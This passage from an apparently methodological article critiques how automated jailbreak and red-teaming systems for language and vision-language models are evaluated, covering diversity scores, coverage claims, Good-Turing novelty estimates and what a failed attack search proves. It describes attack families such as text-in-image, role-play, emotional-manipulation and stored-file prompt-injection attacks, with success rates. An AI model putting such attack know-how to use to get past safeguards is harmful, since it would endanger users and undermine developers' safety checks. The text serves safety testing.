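Chen and colleagues also used CLIP to measure the diversity of attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ARMs scored 0.423, SI-Attack 0.294, X-Teaming 0.216 and FigStep 0.205. Part of ARMs' high score may come from differences in appearance rather than strategy. ARMs can present a request as a flowchart, a chat window or a news report, which look very different, but Chen and colleagues group the chat window and the news report under the same pattern.

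Input diversity may be a poor guide to how many kinds of harm an attack covers. Chen and colleagues tested the same victim on 45 categories of harm, most of them with five goals each. ARMs scored above zero in all 45, X-Teaming in 44 and SI-Attack in 31. X-Teaming, a multi-turn text attack, covered many more categories than SI-Attack even though its inputs were less varied. ARMs did best on both diversity and coverage, which is stronger evidence of breadth than either measure alone.

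### Distances between strategy descriptions

Li and colleagues measured the diversity of TreeTeaming's strategies separately from that of its prompts and images. They joined each strategy's name to the prompt generated for it, embedded the result with CLIP, and measured its distance to its nearest neighbours. For comparison, they pooled 15 published methods, including FigStep, MML and TRUST-VLM.

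With 15 strategies per set, TreeTeaming's sets scored between 0.275 and 0.279 in the runs against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the published pool scored 0.263. Li and colleagues conclude that TreeTeaming found a more diverse set of strategies than the known techniques combined. The difference is only about 5 or 6%, and the pool scores higher in smaller sets. With five strategies, the pool scored 0.215 and the GPT-4o run scored 0.205.

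The calculation also makes the difference hard to interpret. Li and colleagues set the number of neighbours to $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of strategies, so every other strategy counts as a neighbour. The score must then be either the average distance to all the others or the distance to the farthest one. The scores rise with $n$, from 0.205 for five strategies to 0.268 for ten and 0.275 for 15. An average over random samples shouldn't rise like this, but the distance to the farthest strategy should, because a larger set is more likely to contain an outlier.

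If the score does use the farthest strategy, it can't detect near-copies. Fourteen versions of one idea plus one unrelated idea could score as high as fifteen different ideas, because every strategy would be far from at least one other. The distance to the closest strategy would detect duplicates much better.

The other strategy measure, nearest-neighbour entropy, has a different problem. Its values are almost equal to the logarithm of the number of strategies:

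| Strategies | Natural logarithm | Published pool | TreeTeaming on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.609 | 1.604 | 1.612 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 2.282 | 2.301 |
| 15 | 2.708 | 2.694 | 2.705 |

Most of each score therefore seems to reflect the number of strategies. Something else also affects it, since the flat list that Li and colleagues compared with the tree scored only 2.538 on GPT-4o with 15 strategies. By this measure, the tree did better than the flat list and about as well as the published pool. The tree started from one example, so matching 15 separately invented methods is still a good result, though a more modest one than discovering a wider range than all of them.

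Even a perfect measure of distance would compare only the strategies' descriptions, not the weaknesses they exploit. A more direct test would be to train the victim model to resist one strategy and then retry the others. Any that also stopped working would probably share a weakness with the first, even if their descriptions were very different.

### Whether IDEATOR includes earlier attacks

An appendix to *IDEATOR* takes another approach to coverage. It argues that the system's attacks include those of earlier methods, so its ASR must be at least as high as theirs. The argument has four steps:

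1. As the number of starts and rounds grows without limit, the attacks that IDEATOR generates approach a complete set, $A_\infty$, of everything it could produce.
2. Some of its attacks add text to a picture related to the request. These closely resemble MM-SafetyBench's attacks, so the two kinds are comparable.
3. $A_\infty$ therefore includes the equivalent of MM-SafetyBench's attacks, and IDEATOR's ASR must be at least as high as MM-SafetyBench's.
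4. IDEATOR also produces other kinds of attack, such as role play and emotional manipulation. $A_\infty$ therefore includes the attacks of all those methods, and IDEATOR's ASR must be at least as high as that of the best one.

In symbols, the central step is

$$A_\infty \supseteq A_{\text{picture+text}} \approx A_{\text{MM-SafetyBench}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{ASR}_{\text{IDEATOR}} \ge \text{ASR}_{\text{MM-SafetyBench}}.$$

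The approximate equality ($\approx$) is the weak point here because the evidence for it is a set of example images that look alike, and attacks that look alike can have very different success rates. Li and colleagues found that adding a harmless object to FigStep's images turned a weak attack on GPT-4o into a very effective one. A system that could produce only the original FigStep images would have missed nearly all of the improved attack's successes, even though the two sets of images look very similar. Likewise, a system that produces some role-play attacks may not produce every role-play attack that works.

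Unlimited search would solve this problem but make the claim almost meaningless. Given unlimited time, a program that chose characters and pixels at random would also produce every attack that anyone has ever made, including all of MM-SafetyBench, but nobody would use it as a red teamer. The useful measure is how likely an attacker is to produce a working attack within its budget.

If a kind of attack appears in each independent attempt with probability $\pi$, the chance that it appears at least once in 21 attempts is $1-(1-\pi)^{21}$. This is 89% when $\pi$ is 10%, but only 19% when $\pi$ is 1%. An attack can therefore belong to $A_\infty$ and still be missing from most real runs.

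*IDEATOR*'s results contradict the inequality when attempts are few. IDEATOR succeeded on fewer goals than MM-SafetyBench when it had one attempt or three fresh starts, and its lead with all 21 attempts could come from the extra tries alone. MML's lead over TreeTeaming on GPT-4o also contradicts the inequality, because TreeTeaming had the tools to build similar images.

The appendix also estimates the combined effect of several attack types. If type $i$ has a success rate of $\text{ASR}_i$ and the types succeed independently, the overall rate is

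$$1 - \prod_{i}(1 - \text{ASR}_i).$$

If two types each succeeded on 60% of the goals, and their successes were independent, together they would succeed on 84%. But goals that are hard for one type are often hard for another, and if both types succeeded on exactly the same goals, the total would stay at 60%. The formula assumes independence, so it probably overstates what each added type contributes.

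The argument supports the weaker conclusion that an attacker able to produce several kinds of attack has more ways to succeed than one restricted to a single kind. To show that such an attacker covers the earlier methods in practice, researchers would have to label its successes within a fixed budget and compare the goals on which each method worked.

### How much the same attacker would still find

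Plotting coverage against the number of attacks is one way to judge whether a search is nearly finished. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks on personal-assistant agents, using the 108 possible pairings of nine kinds of harm with 12 strategies. By 500 samples, the system had covered more than 95 pairings when the malicious instructions were already in the agent's stored files, and more than 65 when the attack had to put them there. Coverage kept rising after that in both cases, but more slowly.

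The text describes these 500 samples as successful, but the plot's caption describes them as generated. The caption is probably right, because the harder kind of attack succeeded about 20% of the time. At that rate, the 1,500 samples that Li, Hu and colleagues mention would contain only about 300 successes.

The curve may also be somewhat too high. The system assigns a harm and a strategy before it writes each attack. Li, Hu and colleagues describe four validation checks, but none of them tests whether the finished attack uses the assigned strategy. AUTOPI did test this, and about a quarter of its successes lacked the intended sub-technique.

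The slope of such a curve shows how likely the next success is to add something new. The Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives this chance from a simple count. If an attacker has $N$ successes and $n_1$ of them are the only ones of their family, then

$$\Pr(\text{next success belongs to a new family}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}.$$

Suppose an attacker has found 40 successful jailbreaks, and three of them are each the only one from its family. The chance that the next successful jailbreak belongs to a new family is about $3/40 = 7.5\%$.

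This works because each of the 40 successes can be treated as if it came last, and exactly three of them would have been new given the other 39. If $p_i$ is the chance that one of this attacker's successes belongs to family $i$, then the chance that success number $N+1$ is new is, on average, $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N$. The expected value of $n_1/N$ is almost the same, $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$.

The 7.5% estimate is rough because it rests on three successes, and its standard error is at least four percentage points. It is also a chance per success, not per attempt. If the 40 successes took 2,100 attempts (100 goals with 21 attempts each), a new family would appear about once in 700 further attempts.

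The estimate assumes that successes are independent and that the attacker doesn't change. IDEATOR's fresh starts come close to meeting these assumptions for any one goal, but its revisions don't. AutoRedClaw steers towards pairings it has rarely covered, so its past successes may understate the chance of finding something new. Stopping at the first success on each goal causes a different error, because an early success can keep the attacker from trying other strategies that would also have worked. To use the estimate, a tester should run the attacker for a fixed number of attempts per goal and record every success.

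Most importantly, the probabilities $p_i$ are specific to one attacker. A family that this attacker never uses has $p_i = 0$, so it adds nothing to either sum, even if another attacker could use it to jailbreak the victim every time. A text-only attacker could run until no family had exactly one success and get an estimate of zero without testing any weakness that involves images.

AUTOPI's results show that such blind spots exist. Its sweep never succeeded with three techniques that worked for at least one competing attacker, and the competitors never succeeded with six that worked for AUTOPI. Together they covered all 34 techniques. When a search has levelled off, running a different attacker or asking people, who found many of today's strategies first, can therefore reveal more than extending the search.

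### What a failed search shows

The same reasoning applies when a search finds nothing. If 2,100 independent attempts all fail, a success rate above about 0.14% per attempt is unlikely (by the usual 95% standard). This is strong evidence about one attacker, with one set of goals and one version of the victim, but it doesn't limit how often a different attacker could succeed. In Li and colleagues' tests, FigStep never worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while MML succeeded on most of the same questions.

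Damianakis and Psounis express this limit as an inequality. In terms of ASR, let $a_s$ be the success rate of the best possible attacker that uses only strategy $s$. If testers try the strategies in $T$, which is part of the full set $S$, then

$$\max_{s \in T} a_s \le \max_{s \in S} a_s.$$

The highest success rate testers find is therefore a lower bound on how vulnerable the victim is. More testing can raise this bound, but a failed search does not establish an upper bound unless the tester has reason to think $T$ contains the victim's weakest point. In practice, even the lower bound may be too low, because a real attacker seldom uses a strategy as well as possible.

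A failed search is still evidence of safety, and its strength depends on how likely the attacker was to find a failure if one existed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a serious weakness, and that the attacker never reports one by mistake. After a failed search, the developer's estimate should fall as follows:

| Chance that the attacker would find the weakness | Remaining chance that the weakness exists |
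|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

Developers rarely know what share of a model's weaknesses an automated attacker finds, and a high attack success rate on other models is only a rough guide to it. They could measure this share by training several known weaknesses into copies of the model and checking how many the attacker finds. The planted weaknesses would have to resemble natural ones, which is hard to ensure for a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.
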